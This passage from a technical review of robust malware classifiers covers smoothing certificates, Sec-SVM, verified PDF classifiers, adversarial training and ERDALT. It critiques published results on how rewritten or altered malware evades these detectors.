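These certificates cover an attacker who overwrites a block of incriminating bytes, but not one who deletes the block, because deletion also shifts the bytes after it. Unlike a monotonic classifier, a majority vote fails once the attacker adds enough benign pieces. Gibert and colleagues confirmed that detection drops considerably when the inserted content is at least as large as the original file.

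These radii are hundreds of times larger than those of RS-Del, but only for changes in one place. Suppose a 250,000-byte file is split into 489 pieces of 512 bytes, and the classifier labels every piece malicious. By the condition above, an attacker can overwrite a single block of about 124,000 bytes, half the file, without changing the verdict. But if the attacker changes one byte in each of 245 pieces, all of those labels may switch to benign, which would change the majority verdict. The limit for scattered changes is therefore 244 bytes at best, not much more than the 137 bytes for RS-Del. Rewriting typically makes scattered changes, and the 200 altered calls in the earlier example could use up most of this limit.

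Saha and colleagues also tested two attacks that rewrite code throughout the file, which their guarantee doesn't cover. The attack that moves blocks of code succeeded for 89.5% of malicious files against MalConv and for 1% to 42% against the different versions of DRSM. When DRSM used 16 or more windows, none of the attacks that used full knowledge of MalConv succeeded more than about 5% of the time.

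Saha and colleagues suggest that the attacks' changes are spread over many windows and have too little effect in each one to change its vote. However, the attacks were designed to fool the MalConv network inside the system, not the majority vote. They acknowledge that they did not test an attacker who tries to alter every window, and describe such an attack as challenging but feasible.

Gibert and colleagues also found their method far more robust than RS-Del, but they set RS-Del to delete only 3% of bytes. The original RS-Del experiments deleted between 90% and 99.9%. A deletion rate of 3% is too low to certify even one byte, so the comparison is weak evidence of how RS-Del performs at the rates its designers used. In the original attack tests, RS-Del kept 3% of bytes, so Gibert and colleagues may have confused the share kept with the share deleted.

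### A certificate for features instead of bytes

Byte changes may affect a classifier less if it uses engineered features, because many different files have similar features. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) apply randomized smoothing to the 2,381 features of an earlier version of EMBER and claim a guarantee against programs that rewrite their own code.

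They divide the features into groups of about 50. To make a damaged copy, they set 20% of the groups to zero and add random noise to 10% of the remaining features. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3. A set of decision trees classifies 50 copies, and the majority decides. From the vote, they calculate a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the majority's share and then a radius

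$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In their example, 90 of 100 copies vote malicious, and the radius is 0.23. They conclude that the label stays the same for every feature list within a straight-line distance of 0.23 from the original.

This conclusion doesn't follow. The formula comes from work on images, and its proof requires noise on every feature. Here, a given feature receives noise in only 8% of copies, becomes zero in 20% and stays unchanged in 72%.

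The formula can give a radius that is too large. Suppose the underlying classifier flags a file when one feature is above zero, the kind of rule that decision trees learn, and the feature's value is 0.001. Every copy that leaves the feature unchanged gets a malicious vote, as do about half of the copies that add noise to it. Malicious votes make up 76% of the total, and the formula gives a radius of 0.21. But if the attacker lowers the feature by 0.002, the malicious share drops to about 4%, and the verdict changes.

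Even a valid radius of this size would cover few rewritten programs. Many EMBER features are counts. Adding one imported function raises the import count by one, which is more than four times the radius in the example. Rescaling the features could change this, but Giri and colleagues describe no such step. A defender could check whether a particular rewritten file's features lie within the radius, but the certificate does not identify any type of rewriting, such as swapping calls or reordering code, that always stays within it.

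Giri and colleagues nevertheless write that the label is guaranteed whatever the rewriting program changes. They found that most rewritten files had features over 99% similar to the originals, but they used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, not the distance between them. If both lists contain a file size of several hundred thousand, they can differ by hundreds in other features and still be more than 99% similar.

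The experiment with rewritten malware doesn't support the claim either. The unprotected classifier detected 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one 99.86%, so smoothing had almost no room to improve detection. The two differed clearly only when the researchers also added random noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, the unprotected classifier detected 84.14% and the smoothed one 99.60%. But the smoothed classifier had trained on similar noise, and random changes to a feature list may not correspond to any working program.

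## Training classifiers so that a few removals are not enough

A certificate based on the number of changed bytes covers little rewriting, because even a small rewrite can change many bytes. Defenders can instead count removed features and train the classifier so that no verdict depends on only a few features.

In the toy score, a file with three indicators weighing 3, 1 and 1 scores 5 against a threshold of 4, so removing the first indicator is enough to evade detection. If the same 5 points come from five indicators weighing 1 each, removing one leaves a score of 4, which the classifier still flags, so the attacker has to remove two.

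### How the largest weight limits removal

Let $m = f(S) - t$ be the margin between a file's score and the threshold, and let $w_{\max}$ be the largest weight. Removing $k$ features lowers the score by at most $k\,w_{\max}$, so the file stays flagged whenever

$$k\,w_{\max} \le m$$

The attacker needs at least $\lfloor m / w_{\max} \rfloor + 1$ removals, where $m$ is the margin, $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight, and the brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 1, the minimum is one removal when the largest weight is 3 and two when it is 1.

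Capping the weights does not always increase the number of removals needed to evade the classifier, because it can also shrink the margin by which a malicious file's score exceeds the threshold. For example, if the defender caps each weight at 1, a file with three indicators scores at most 3, and a classifier with a higher threshold misses it even without an attack. Spreading the evidence across many features works only for malware that has many indicators. It can also cause false alarms, because a classifier that still flags a file after any two removals must also flag a benign program whose features match those that remain.

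A classifier can combine this bound with monotonicity by keeping every weight between 0 and a cap $c$. Additions then cannot lower the score, and each removal lowers it by at most $c$, so a flagged file stays flagged after unlimited additions and up to $m/c$ removals. The same guarantee covers rewriting that removes no more than $m/c$ of the original features.

### Sec-SVM

Sec-SVM, the hardened version of Drebin, caps the weights but still allows negative ones. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, kept Drebin's training method, a support vector machine, and added a lower and an upper limit for each weight:

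$$w_k^{\text{lb}} \le w_k \le w_k^{\text{ub}}$$

They show that the average fall in the score per feature added or removed can never exceed the largest absolute weight. To choose the limits, they simulated attacks on held-out data and looked for a good balance between detection with and without an attack.

The main experiment used 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps and the 10,000 strings that best distinguished them. In one setting, the attacker could only add strings. In the other, they could also remove strings from the app's code, but not from the manifest, because removing permissions would limit what the app can do. The strongest attacker knew every weight and changed the most influential strings first.

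At a false positive rate of 1%, this attacker needed two changes to reduce the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60%, and 15 changes to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though 15 is only 7.5 times 2. The largest weight averaged 0.5 in Sec-SVM and about 2.5 in the ordinary classifier. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary classifier.

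Training also gave Sec-SVM larger weights for features common in malware than for those common in benign apps, so an attacker gained more by removing malware features than by adding benign ones. The attack removed all five of the features it changed most often against Sec-SVM, whereas it mostly added features against the ordinary classifier.

These attacks edited lists of features and did not produce working apps. Demontis and colleagues argue that changing many features in a real app is difficult because one mistake in the code can make Android close the app. This argument was reasonable in 2017, before Pierazzi and colleagues automated edits that add features.

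Demontis and colleagues also processed about 1,500 malicious apps with a commercial obfuscator, using seven combinations of techniques. The detection rate never fell below 90% at a false positive rate of 1%, and Sec-SVM typically did better than the ordinary classifier. Encrypting the app's classes, the units that make up its code, had the largest effect. It removed many of the function calls that Drebin records but left the manifest almost intact. The test is weak evidence of how the classifiers would fare against a determined attacker, because the obfuscator was not aimed at any classifier and hid only part of each app. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that a packer hiding all the code might evade the system completely.

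Sec-SVM is now mainly of historical interest. In the MalSets comparison, Herzog and colleagues found that a white-box attacker who only added content could get every app Sec-SVM had detected past it. When the attacked apps entered the monthly retraining, the attack still succeeded on 85.8% of detected malware, and on 90.0% when the attacker also tried to keep the apps from being selected for labelling. Requiring 15 changes instead of two helps little against an attacker who can insert up to 100 pieces of code, each of which may add several features.

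### Counting branches of a document

In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues measure the distance between two PDFs by counting the top-level branches of the object tree that differ, rather than individual features. These branches sit directly under the root and separately hold the pages, the metadata and any action that runs when someone opens the document. Deleting one metadata field therefore counts as one change, and so does adding a thousand pages.

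Their classifier is a small neural network that reads 3,514 yes-or-no path features, as the monotonic trees do. The 42 possible top-level branches vary greatly in size. Changing the metadata can alter at most four features, while changing the pages can alter 1,195.

They train the network on the worst case as well as on the original document. If $x$ is a document with the correct label $y$, and $D(x)$ is the set of all documents an attacker could make from it within the chosen limit, training minimises

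$$\ell(y, f(x)) + \max_{\tilde{x} \in D(x)} \ell(y, f(\tilde{x}))$$

where $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer is. The network cannot try every document in $D(x)$, because the pages branch alone allows $2^{1195}$ combinations of features.

Chen, Wang and colleagues instead calculate with ranges. If the attacker may delete anything in the metadata branch, each feature present there could end up as 0 or 1, so it gets the range from 0 to 1. All other features keep their values. Ranges are then calculated for each layer of the network in turn. For example, a neuron that computes $2a - b$ from two such features has a range from −1 to 2. If the final ranges show that the malicious score always exceeds the benign one, no deletion in that branch can change the verdict.

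The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones, so this method sometimes fails to certify a safe document, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Symbolic interval analysis, the version used here, keeps the ranges narrower by tracking which inputs each value depends on. Training then adjusts the weights so that the proof succeeds for as many documents as possible.

The table shows the results on the test set. The last four columns give the share of malicious documents for which the researchers proved that no change of the given kind leads to a benign verdict.

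| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Deletion, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Insertion, one branch | Insertion anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.95% | 0.07% | 90.25% | 49.82% | 0% | 0% |
| Against deletion in one branch | 99.84% | 0.33% | 99.77% | 89.43% | 0% | 0% |
| Against deletion in two branches | 99.54% | 1.04% | 99.94% | 99.77% | 0% | 0% |
| Against insertion in one branch | 99.72% | 0.59% | 46.43% | 1.26% | 99.77% | 0% |
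| Against deletion and insertion in one branch | 99.74% | 0.56% | 99.68% | 85.28% | 91.86% | 0% |
| The same, and insertion anywhere | 99.15% | 1.89% | 99.03% | 58.58% | 99.00% | 88.99% |
| Monotonic trees (100 trees) | 99.04% | 1.78% | 7.67% | 0% | 99.04% | 99.04% |

Training against insertion in one branch reduced the share of documents with a proof against deletion in one branch from 90% to 46%. This fits the earlier explanation for the monotonic trees' weakness to deletion, but a classifier can still have proofs against both insertion and deletion for most documents. The network trained against all three kinds of change had about the same false positive rate as the monotonic trees. It was provably safe against deletion in one branch for 99% of malicious documents, compared with 8% for the trees, but its guarantee against unlimited insertion covered 89% of documents, compared with 99%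 for the trees.

Both robustly trained networks had false positive rates well above that of the ordinary network. Of the 2,698 benign documents in the test set, the ordinary network wrongly flagged about two, the network trained against deletion and insertion in one branch flagged about 15, and the one that also resisted insertion anywhere flagged about 51.

The certificates cover deletion and insertion separately, so they do not guarantee that a classifier withstands rewriting, which combines the two. Chen, Wang and colleagues left out replacement because it can be viewed as a combination of insertions and deletions, but certifying each change alone does not certify the combination. Suppose a document has a margin of 1, and the worst deletion and the worst insertion each lower its score by 1. The document passes both tests, but an attacker who makes both changes lowers the score by 2 and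 evades detection.

### EvadeML and other attacks beyond the limits

The researchers also tested attackers who ignored the certified limits. The most realistic attack was based on EvadeML, which Xu, Qi and Evans introduced in 2016. EvadeML searches for an evasive version of a malicious PDF by deleting, inserting and replacing objects, guided by the classifier's score. It uses a test environment to check that the document still behaves maliciously.

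An improved version of this search started from 495 malicious documents and eventually got all of them past both the ordinary network and the network trained against deletion and insertion in one branch. The ordinary network missed its first document after 49 feature changes and its last after 133, while the network with certified training missed its first after 159 and its last after 475. Evading it also took up to 21 times as many edits to the document.

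Even so, completely evading any one of these models took between three days and two weeks on a desktop computer. Two weeks for 495 documents is about 40 minutes per document. Most attackers could spend that long, provided they can query the classifier freely and see its scores.

The original search did poorly against the two models that resisted insertion anywhere, the monotonic trees and the network trained against all three kinds of change. It correctly favoured deletion but sometimes deleted the exploit. The researchers therefore designed attacks for each defence, including the one that defeated the monotonic trees by moving the exploit. Against the network, they moved the exploit and spread the edits over many branches, but after three weeks the network still detected 44% of the documents. They attribute this to the search getting stuck and write that it needs improvement, so 44% is not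 a reliable estimate of how many documents the network would detect under a better attack.

None of the certificates covers malicious content inserted into a benign document, because they cover only changes to a document that is already malicious. The network trained against deletion and insertion in one branch detected none of the 250 documents made this way. The network that was also robust to insertion anywhere detected 50.8%, about five documents more than the monotonic trees.

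### Properties that hold for every input

The PDF certificates apply to particular documents, and the percentages describe the test set, which new malware may differ from. A document without a certificate has no guarantee. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, train classifiers with properties that hold for every possible input. Their approach distinguishes low-cost features, which an attacker can easily set to any value, from all the others.

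They define five properties, which apply to removal in different ways:

- Monotonicity does not prevent an attacker from lowering the score by removing an incriminating feature.
- Stability limits how much any single change to a chosen feature can alter the score. The change can be a removal.
- High confidence protects samples that the classifier considers malicious with a probability of at least, say, 98%. Changing low-cost features cannot make them benign.
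- Redundancy divides the low-cost features into groups. To evade a high-confidence verdict, the attacker has to change something in every group.
- Small neighbourhood limits the effect of small changes to any number of features. The experiments allow changes of up to 1.5 standard deviations, but removing a yes-or-no feature is a change of at least two, so this property does not cover it.

Stability extends the weight bound to classifiers that are not simple sums. If $F$ is the score, the property requires

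$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le c$$

whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ in only one stable feature. An attacker who changes $k$ of them can make the changes one at a time, and each step lowers the score by at most $c$. The total fall is therefore at most $kc$. Since the classifier flags samples with a score of 0 or more, a sample with a score of at least $kc$ stays flagged.

Redundancy is more useful when features tend to disappear together. Suppose these features form groups $J_1, \ldots, J_M$, and $g$ converts the classifier's score $F(x)$ into a probability. If $g(F(x)) \ge 0.98$ and the attacker leaves at least one group and all the hard-to-change features untouched, then $F(x') \ge 0$, so the verdict stays the same even if the attacker alters every feature in the other groups. One group in the experiments contained two measures of how many tweets an account had posted, which a spammer would probably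 change together.

To train such a classifier, Chen, Liao and colleagues build a set of decision trees one at a time. After adding each tree, a verifier searches for a pair of inputs that violates one of the properties. If it finds one, the training program adjusts the classifier to rule out that counterexample, and the verifier searches again. Training for that tree ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists. The algorithm can fail to find a suitable classifier, though it found one in their experiments.

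They tested the method on websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, on Twitter spam accounts and on spam links, but not on malware files. For the spam accounts, the costs were moderate:

| Property | Spam accounts detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary trees) | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
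| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

For the spam links, limiting the influence of low-cost features worked better than discarding them. A classifier with the high-confidence property detected 97.6% of the links, while one trained only on high-cost features detected 79.9%. However, the classifier with the property raised false alarms on 5.4% of benign links, compared with 1.5% for ordinary trees.

Even proven stability can protect very few samples. The spam classifiers had a stability limit of $c = 8$, so stability alone guarantees that a verdict survives one change only if the score is at least 8, which the usual logistic function converts to a probability of 99.97%.

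The website classifier has the opposite problem. It satisfies the high-confidence property automatically, because it never gives any website a 98% probability of being malicious. Its seven features each had a limit of 0.1, so the scores of any two websites can differ by at most 0.7. Since the classifier labels some websites benign, every score must be below 0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 67%. Defenders who use these properties should also report how many malicious samples they protect.

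Training is also slow. A typical model took 29 hours to train for the spam accounts, which have 15 features, and three days for the links, which have 25, while ordinary trees took one minute. EMBER has more than 2,300 features and Drebin's classifiers commonly use 10,000, so it is unclear whether the verifier could handle a malware classifier.

### Later work on PDF malware

*CARE* (2022) certifies accuracy on PDFs from the same public collection when an attacker changes a limited number of features. It combines a neural network that reads all 3,514 features with logical rules about a few of them. One rule is that a malicious document contains an action that runs when the document opens. Such rules give the classifier evidence beyond the network's output, but they can also fail under attack. The attack that moved exploits to different triggers suggests that malware does not always need the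 opening action.

CertRob, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies randomized smoothing to PDF features. According to Giri and colleagues, it constrains the smoothing based on the features and sets priorities using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a verdict. It aims to resist attacks on real files as well as on feature lists. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (2025) instead seeks robustness by converting documents into an intermediate representation for a language model.

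### When one transformation removes many features

Spreading the evidence across features increases the number of changes an attacker needs, in both the proofs and the experiments. Whether this makes the attack more work depends on how many features each change removes. Large changes need not make malware less useful, so needing more changes deters an attacker only if they take more work.

Of the five indicators in the earlier example, each weighing 1, three might be function calls in an app's code and two might be permissions in its manifest. The bound is still correct, since the attacker must remove two features. But a program that encrypts the code removes all three function calls in one automated step, lowering the score to 2. This can be easier for the attacker than removing a single call by hand.

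The number of features an attack changes can also overstate the damage it does. Class encryption removed many features from the apps that Demontis and colleagues tested, yet the classifiers still detected at least 90% of them. Two well-chosen changes were enough to reduce the ordinary classifier's detection rate to 60%. The PDF experiments show a similar mismatch between feature changes and edits to the document. When the researchers tailored the attack to each defence, the monotonic trees missed every document within ten feature changes, while the network trained against deletion and insertion in one branch missed its first document only after 263. But attacks on the certified networks needed only 3.7 times as many edits as attacks on the monotonic trees.

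The defender can adapt the bound by grouping features according to the transformation that removes them. Assume that no weight is negative, and let $C$ be the largest total weight that any one transformation can remove from a file. The file then stays flagged after $k$ transformations whenever

$$kC \le m$$

In the example, encrypting the code removes a total weight of 3, so the file would need an initial score of at least 7 to still be detected. This means the manifest alone would have to provide the 4 points needed for detection. Redundancy expresses the same requirement for more complex classifiers if the defender draws its groups in this way. The branch distance for PDFs also counts many feature changes as one.

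Grouping helps only if a transformation leaves enough evidence. Encrypting an Android app's code leaves most of the manifest intact, but packing a Windows program can leave much less evidence. If nearly all the features that indicate malware belong to one group, reweighting them cannot preserve detection once that group is removed.

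## Learning from altered samples

Grouping features by the transformation that removes them works only if the defender knows what each transformation does to a file. With adversarial training, the classifier learns these effects from examples instead. The defender alters malicious files as an attacker would, labels them malicious and trains the classifier on them.

### How the training works

A round of adversarial training has three steps:

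1. Alter detected malware, without breaking it, so that the current classifier gives it a lower score.
2. Label the altered files malicious and add them to the training data.
3. Retrain the classifier, and attack the new version in the next round.

Suppose the three indicators in the toy score again have weights of 3, 1 and 1, with a threshold of 4. Removing the first indicator lowers the score from 5 to 2. After retraining on such files, the weights might be 1, 2 and 2, so removing the first indicator leaves 4 and the classifier still flags the file. But removing the second now leaves 3, and the classifier misses the file. Another round of retraining might set all three weights to 2, so that the classifier flags a file that has lost any one indicator. It still misses a file that has lost two, because no training file had lost two. It also raises a false alarm on any benign program that contains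 two of the three.

The objective in adversarial training resembles the one for the PDF classifiers, which combines the error on the original file with the largest error on any version an attacker could make. Chen, Wang and colleagues calculated an upper limit on that largest error, so their training could produce proofs covering all those versions. Adversarial training instead uses the error on whichever version an attack finds. The largest error may be higher, so a low error on the training samples doesn't prove that the error is low on other versions.

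It therefore matters which changes defenders train on. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) cite earlier findings that careless adversarial training can give little robustness, or even make a classifier more vulnerable to other changes. They conclude that defenders should train only on the transformations they want to defend against. Defenders then need a list of those transformations, as they do for a formal guarantee.

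### Why working samples are expensive

To make a training sample, the defender has to find changes that preserve a program's behaviour and lower the current classifier's score. As the classifier improves, old samples become less useful, so the defender needs new ones.

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv against three attacks. One replaces instructions with equivalents, one moves blocks of code and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, and one appends bytes. One pass through the training data required 220,000 altered files. In earlier work, the instruction-replacing attack had averaged 4,424 seconds per file, and at that rate producing the files would have taken about 31 years.

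The researchers reduced this to between one and ten days by stopping each attack early, fixing slow parts of the software and running more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. They also found and fixed an error in the older software that could break some altered programs.

The two attacks on code work only on unpacked 32-bit Windows programs that a disassembler can read, so the altered samples contain no examples of packing, the easiest way to hide evidence. The researchers also required the original classifier to be confident about each file, which left 69,743 of the 111,395 malicious training files.

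Lucas, Lin and colleagues later estimated in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024) that this kind of training takes 12 to 463 days of processor time per model. Testing the finished model takes another 1 to 35 days.

### Results against rewritten code

Lucas, Pai and colleagues tested the trained models on 100 malicious files. The attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and could run each attack for much longer than the defender had during training. The classifier's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of benign files. The middle three columns of the table give attack success rates. The second row averages four models.

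| Altered files in training | Code moved | Instructions replaced | Bytes appended | Malware detected without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96.1% |
| Code moved | 14% | 15% | 65% | 94.8% |
| All three kinds | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91.2% |

Training on altered samples protected the classifier well only if the changes targeted its weaknesses. Training on samples with randomly moved code reduced the success rate of the code-moving attack only from 90% to 78%, and training on samples with randomly replaced instructions gave no protection.

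Some protection carried over between attacks. Training on moved code protected against replaced instructions almost as well as training on all three kinds of change did, but training on replaced instructions did little against moved code or appended bytes. Lucas and colleagues suggest that protection carries over when two attacks use similar techniques.

Training on all three attacks also helped against changes the model had not seen, such as renaming and adding sections, but only partly. The model detected 49% of the altered files, compared with 23% for the original model.

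This is the best evidence that adversarial training can help against rewriting, because two of the attacks altered existing code in whole programs. However, both attacks made only local changes. Replacing instructions left most of the program unchanged and, even without adversarial training, evaded the classifier only 26% of the time. The experiment didn't include swapping imported functions, encrypting text or recompiling from changed source code.

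### Whether the training samples have to work

Because working samples are so hard to produce, a defender might train on broken ones instead. Lucas, Pai and colleagues tried this by changing the most influential bytes without ensuring that the program still ran. All three attacks became less successful, but the detection rate when there was no attack fell from 96% to 86%.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues improved the method by making the broken samples resemble the real attacks more closely. They report that it can reduce the success of the strongest attack from as much as 100% to less than 20%, while the classifier detects over 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The method needed 91% less computation on average than training on working samples. But they modelled the samples on the same three attacks they used for testing, so the result may not extend to other kinds of rewriting.

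An earlier study reached the opposite conclusion about broken samples. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found that training on altered feature lists protected malware classifiers less than training on altered programs. Adding more altered feature lists did not close the gap. They suspect that changes to feature lists and changes to programs expose different weaknesses.

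A third study, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024), helps explain the disagreement. The researchers trained Android malware classifiers, varying the dataset, features, classifier type and attack used in training. They tested the classifiers against two attacks that produce working apps, one by Pierazzi and colleagues and one called EvadeDroid.

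A neural network using Drebin features gained 63.6% robustness against the Pierazzi attack when trained on samples from that attack, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training the same network on altered feature lists gave it 59.3% robustness against the Pierazzi attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid. When the network used RAMDA, a much smaller set of features, training on EvadeDroid's working apps gave it strong protection against both attacks.

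Bostani and colleagues compared the features changed during training with those changed in the later attack. Training gave the network broad protection when the two sets overlapped. So changing the features that the attacker will change may matter more than producing samples that still work. A smoother decision boundary, which researchers often associate with robustness, did not predict robustness in these tests.

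Broken samples harmed simpler classifiers more. For a linear classifier on Drebin features, training on feature lists with up to 100 changes reduced the F1 score from 86.1 to as low as 72.6, while training on samples from the Pierazzi attack reduced it only to 85.1. The neural network lost no accuracy with either kind of sample. Bostani and colleagues explain that a linear classifier has little flexibility, so adjusting it for new samples can undo what it learned from earlier ones.

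Both test attacks only add code from benign apps. Tests with these attacks can show that protection against one set of additions may fail against another, but not how training affects detection when attackers remove code. A classifier trained only on samples with added code sees no examples of malware with the evidence removed.

### When the attacker has changes the defender lacks

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the attacker has more changes available than the defender used in training. Their attack, Replicant, also inserts pieces of code from benign apps. They trained seven Android classifiers for 15 rounds and then attacked them with full knowledge of each classifier.

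When classifiers were trained on Replicant's samples, Replicant succeeded on an average of 9.9% of malware and the Pierazzi attack on 16.3%. When they were trained on samples from the Pierazzi attack instead, Replicant succeeded on 62.4% and the Pierazzi attack on 35.6%. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the samples. Replicant produced many different versions of each app, while the Pierazzi attack reused a few pieces of code.

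Training on Replicant's more varied samples also lowered accuracy more at first. In the first test month, the average F1 score fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with Replicant's samples and to 77.3 with the others. Over three years, however, the classifiers trained on Replicant's samples scored slightly higher than those without this training, at 29.5 compared with 26.7.

The researchers then withheld half the code pieces from the defender. Replicant succeeded on 8.7% of malware when the attacker used only the defender's half, and on 91.3% when the attacker could use all the pieces. Nearly all the protection disappeared, even though the withheld pieces made the same kind of change as the others, inserting benign code.

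A monotonic classifier resists all these additions without having trained on any of them. Adversarial training is a poor substitute for that guarantee, and its main appeal is that it can also learn from removals, which monotonicity does not cover. Replicant removed nothing, so its results don't show how well learning from removals would work. But if adversarial training fails to protect against unfamiliar additions, a defender has little reason to expect it to protect against an unfamiliar method of removal.

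Protection also fades when the defender updates the classifier with new, unaltered apps. In a test over three years, monthly updates raised the attack success rate against hardened classifiers from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly altered malware to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. The F1 score was then 49.0, close to the 49.8 for monthly updates without any adversarial training. The attack stayed fixed while the classifiers changed, so the very low rates do not apply to an attacker who adapts.

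### Whether protection carries over to a different kind of attack

Replicant and the Pierazzi attack are similar because both insert benign code. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) compared a different pair of attacks, which have little in common. Their Windows classifier turns each file into an image and adapts every month, using older labelled files and 500 recent ones.

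The first attack makes small changes to every part of the image, and the altered image need not correspond to a working program. The second, MalGuise, changes how a real program reaches its functions and adds instructions that do nothing. The table shows averages over five monthly updates and three false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%. The second and third columns give attack success rates.

| Altered files in training | Image changes | Code rewriting | Malware detected without attack | Hours per update |
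|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Changed images, old and new files | 3.2% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Rewritten code, new files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten code, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training against one attack gave no useful protection against the other. The evidence is clearest for the classifiers trained on rewritten code, because every attack on their images still succeeded. A small benefit from training against the image attack would be hard to detect, because the code-rewriting attack succeeded only 12.9% of the time even without that training, and its success rate varied considerably between months.

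That low starting rate comes partly from the classifier. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against an ordinary MalConv. Li, Akil and Bertino suggest that their image network is not very sensitive to small, local changes. The different input representation may therefore have reduced the attack's success more than adversarial training did, though the two classifiers also differ in other ways.

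Even training on image changes protected only against changes of a similar size. When the attacker could change each pixel four times as much as in training, the attack's success rate against the classifier in the second row rose from 3.2% to 75.9%.

The last row shows the danger of replacing too many original files. Altered files replaced the original malware in both the old and the new data, and the classifier then missed more than two-thirds of unaltered malware. Rewriting the older files also took nearly all of the 18.4 hours. Lucas, Pai and colleagues instead used equal numbers of original and altered files in each training step.

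Both research groups suggest running several classifiers together, each trained against a different attack. If the system flags a file whenever any of them does, an attacker has to evade them all. False alarms would also add up, and neither group tested such a system.

### How ERDALT handles substitution

Adversarial training leaves the classifier to work out which evidence survives an attack. ERDALT, the system that Gimenez and colleagues built, also learns from altered files, but it uses them to restrict what the classifier can learn. For each transformation $T$ of a program $P$, it records the change in the features, which the researchers call the perturbation vector:

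$$\delta = \varphi(T(P)) - \varphi(P)$$

In the earlier example of two equivalent file-creation functions, replacing one call changes the counts from $(3, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. The perturbation vector is therefore $(-1, +1)$, and the counts still sum to 3.

ERDALT's first layer, $L$, can form such sums because it is linear, meaning that each output is a weighted sum of the original features with no constant added. If the two counts have weights $a$ and $b$, replacing one call changes the output by $b - a$. During training, ERDALT pushes every output of $L$ for a perturbation vector to be at least zero, which here means $b \ge a$.

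More transformations restrict the weights further:

- If the attacker can also replace the second function with the first, then $a \ge b$, so the two weights must be equal.
- If the attacker can also add calls, neither weight can be negative. The layer can then use the sum of the counts, or a positive multiple of it.
- If the attacker can also delete a call without replacing it, both weights must be zero, and the layer has to ignore both functions.

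These restrictions follow from the condition on $L$. ERDALT can preserve evidence when an attacker replaces one feature with another, because something stays constant during the replacement.

The layers above $L$, written $L'$, are monotonic. Proposition 3 combines the two conditions. If the attacker turns $P$ into $P'$ through $n$ transformations with perturbation vectors $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_n$, the total change in the features is the sum of those vectors. Because $L$ is linear,

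$$L(\varphi(P')) - L(\varphi(P)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0$$

The inputs to $L'$ therefore cannot fall, and neither can the score. The proof allows any number of transformations, in any order.

The method requires a finite set of perturbation vectors, all known during training. This requirement fits call substitution but not packing. EMBER's features for the share of each byte value in a file are also a problem, because adding the same text changes them much more in a small file than in a large one.

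A defender who trains on examples also can't be sure of having every relevant vector. If the samples show one function replacing another but the attacker swaps a different pair, the proof does not cover the change. Gimenez and colleagues therefore describe ERDALT as empirically robust, not certified. A penalty during training encourages $L$ to satisfy the condition but does not guarantee it. The defender can check whether it does afterwards by applying the trained layer to each known vector.

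### What the ERDALT experiment tested

Gimenez and colleagues trained the classifiers on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs and gave each defence 1,033 altered samples. They measured robustness with the same eight attacks they had used to test the hand-picked features, again on 200 detected malicious files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

Their written definition of robustness appears to be reversed. They define it as the share of decisions that at least one attack evaded, but they give 0% to a classifier that every file evaded and 100% to classifiers that no file evaded. The figures make sense only as the share of files that remained detected under all eight attacks.

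| Classifier on EMBER features | ROC AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic network | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Linear layer with ordinary network | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| ERDALT: linear layer and monotonic network | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT with adversarial training | 85.5% | 100% |
| Decision trees on selected features | 93.8% | 100% |
| Random forest on selected features | 95.2% | 100% |

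Monotonicity alone made the network less robust. This makes sense for EMBER, whose byte shares can fall when an attacker adds content. With the linear layer in front, the monotonic network was more robust and slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

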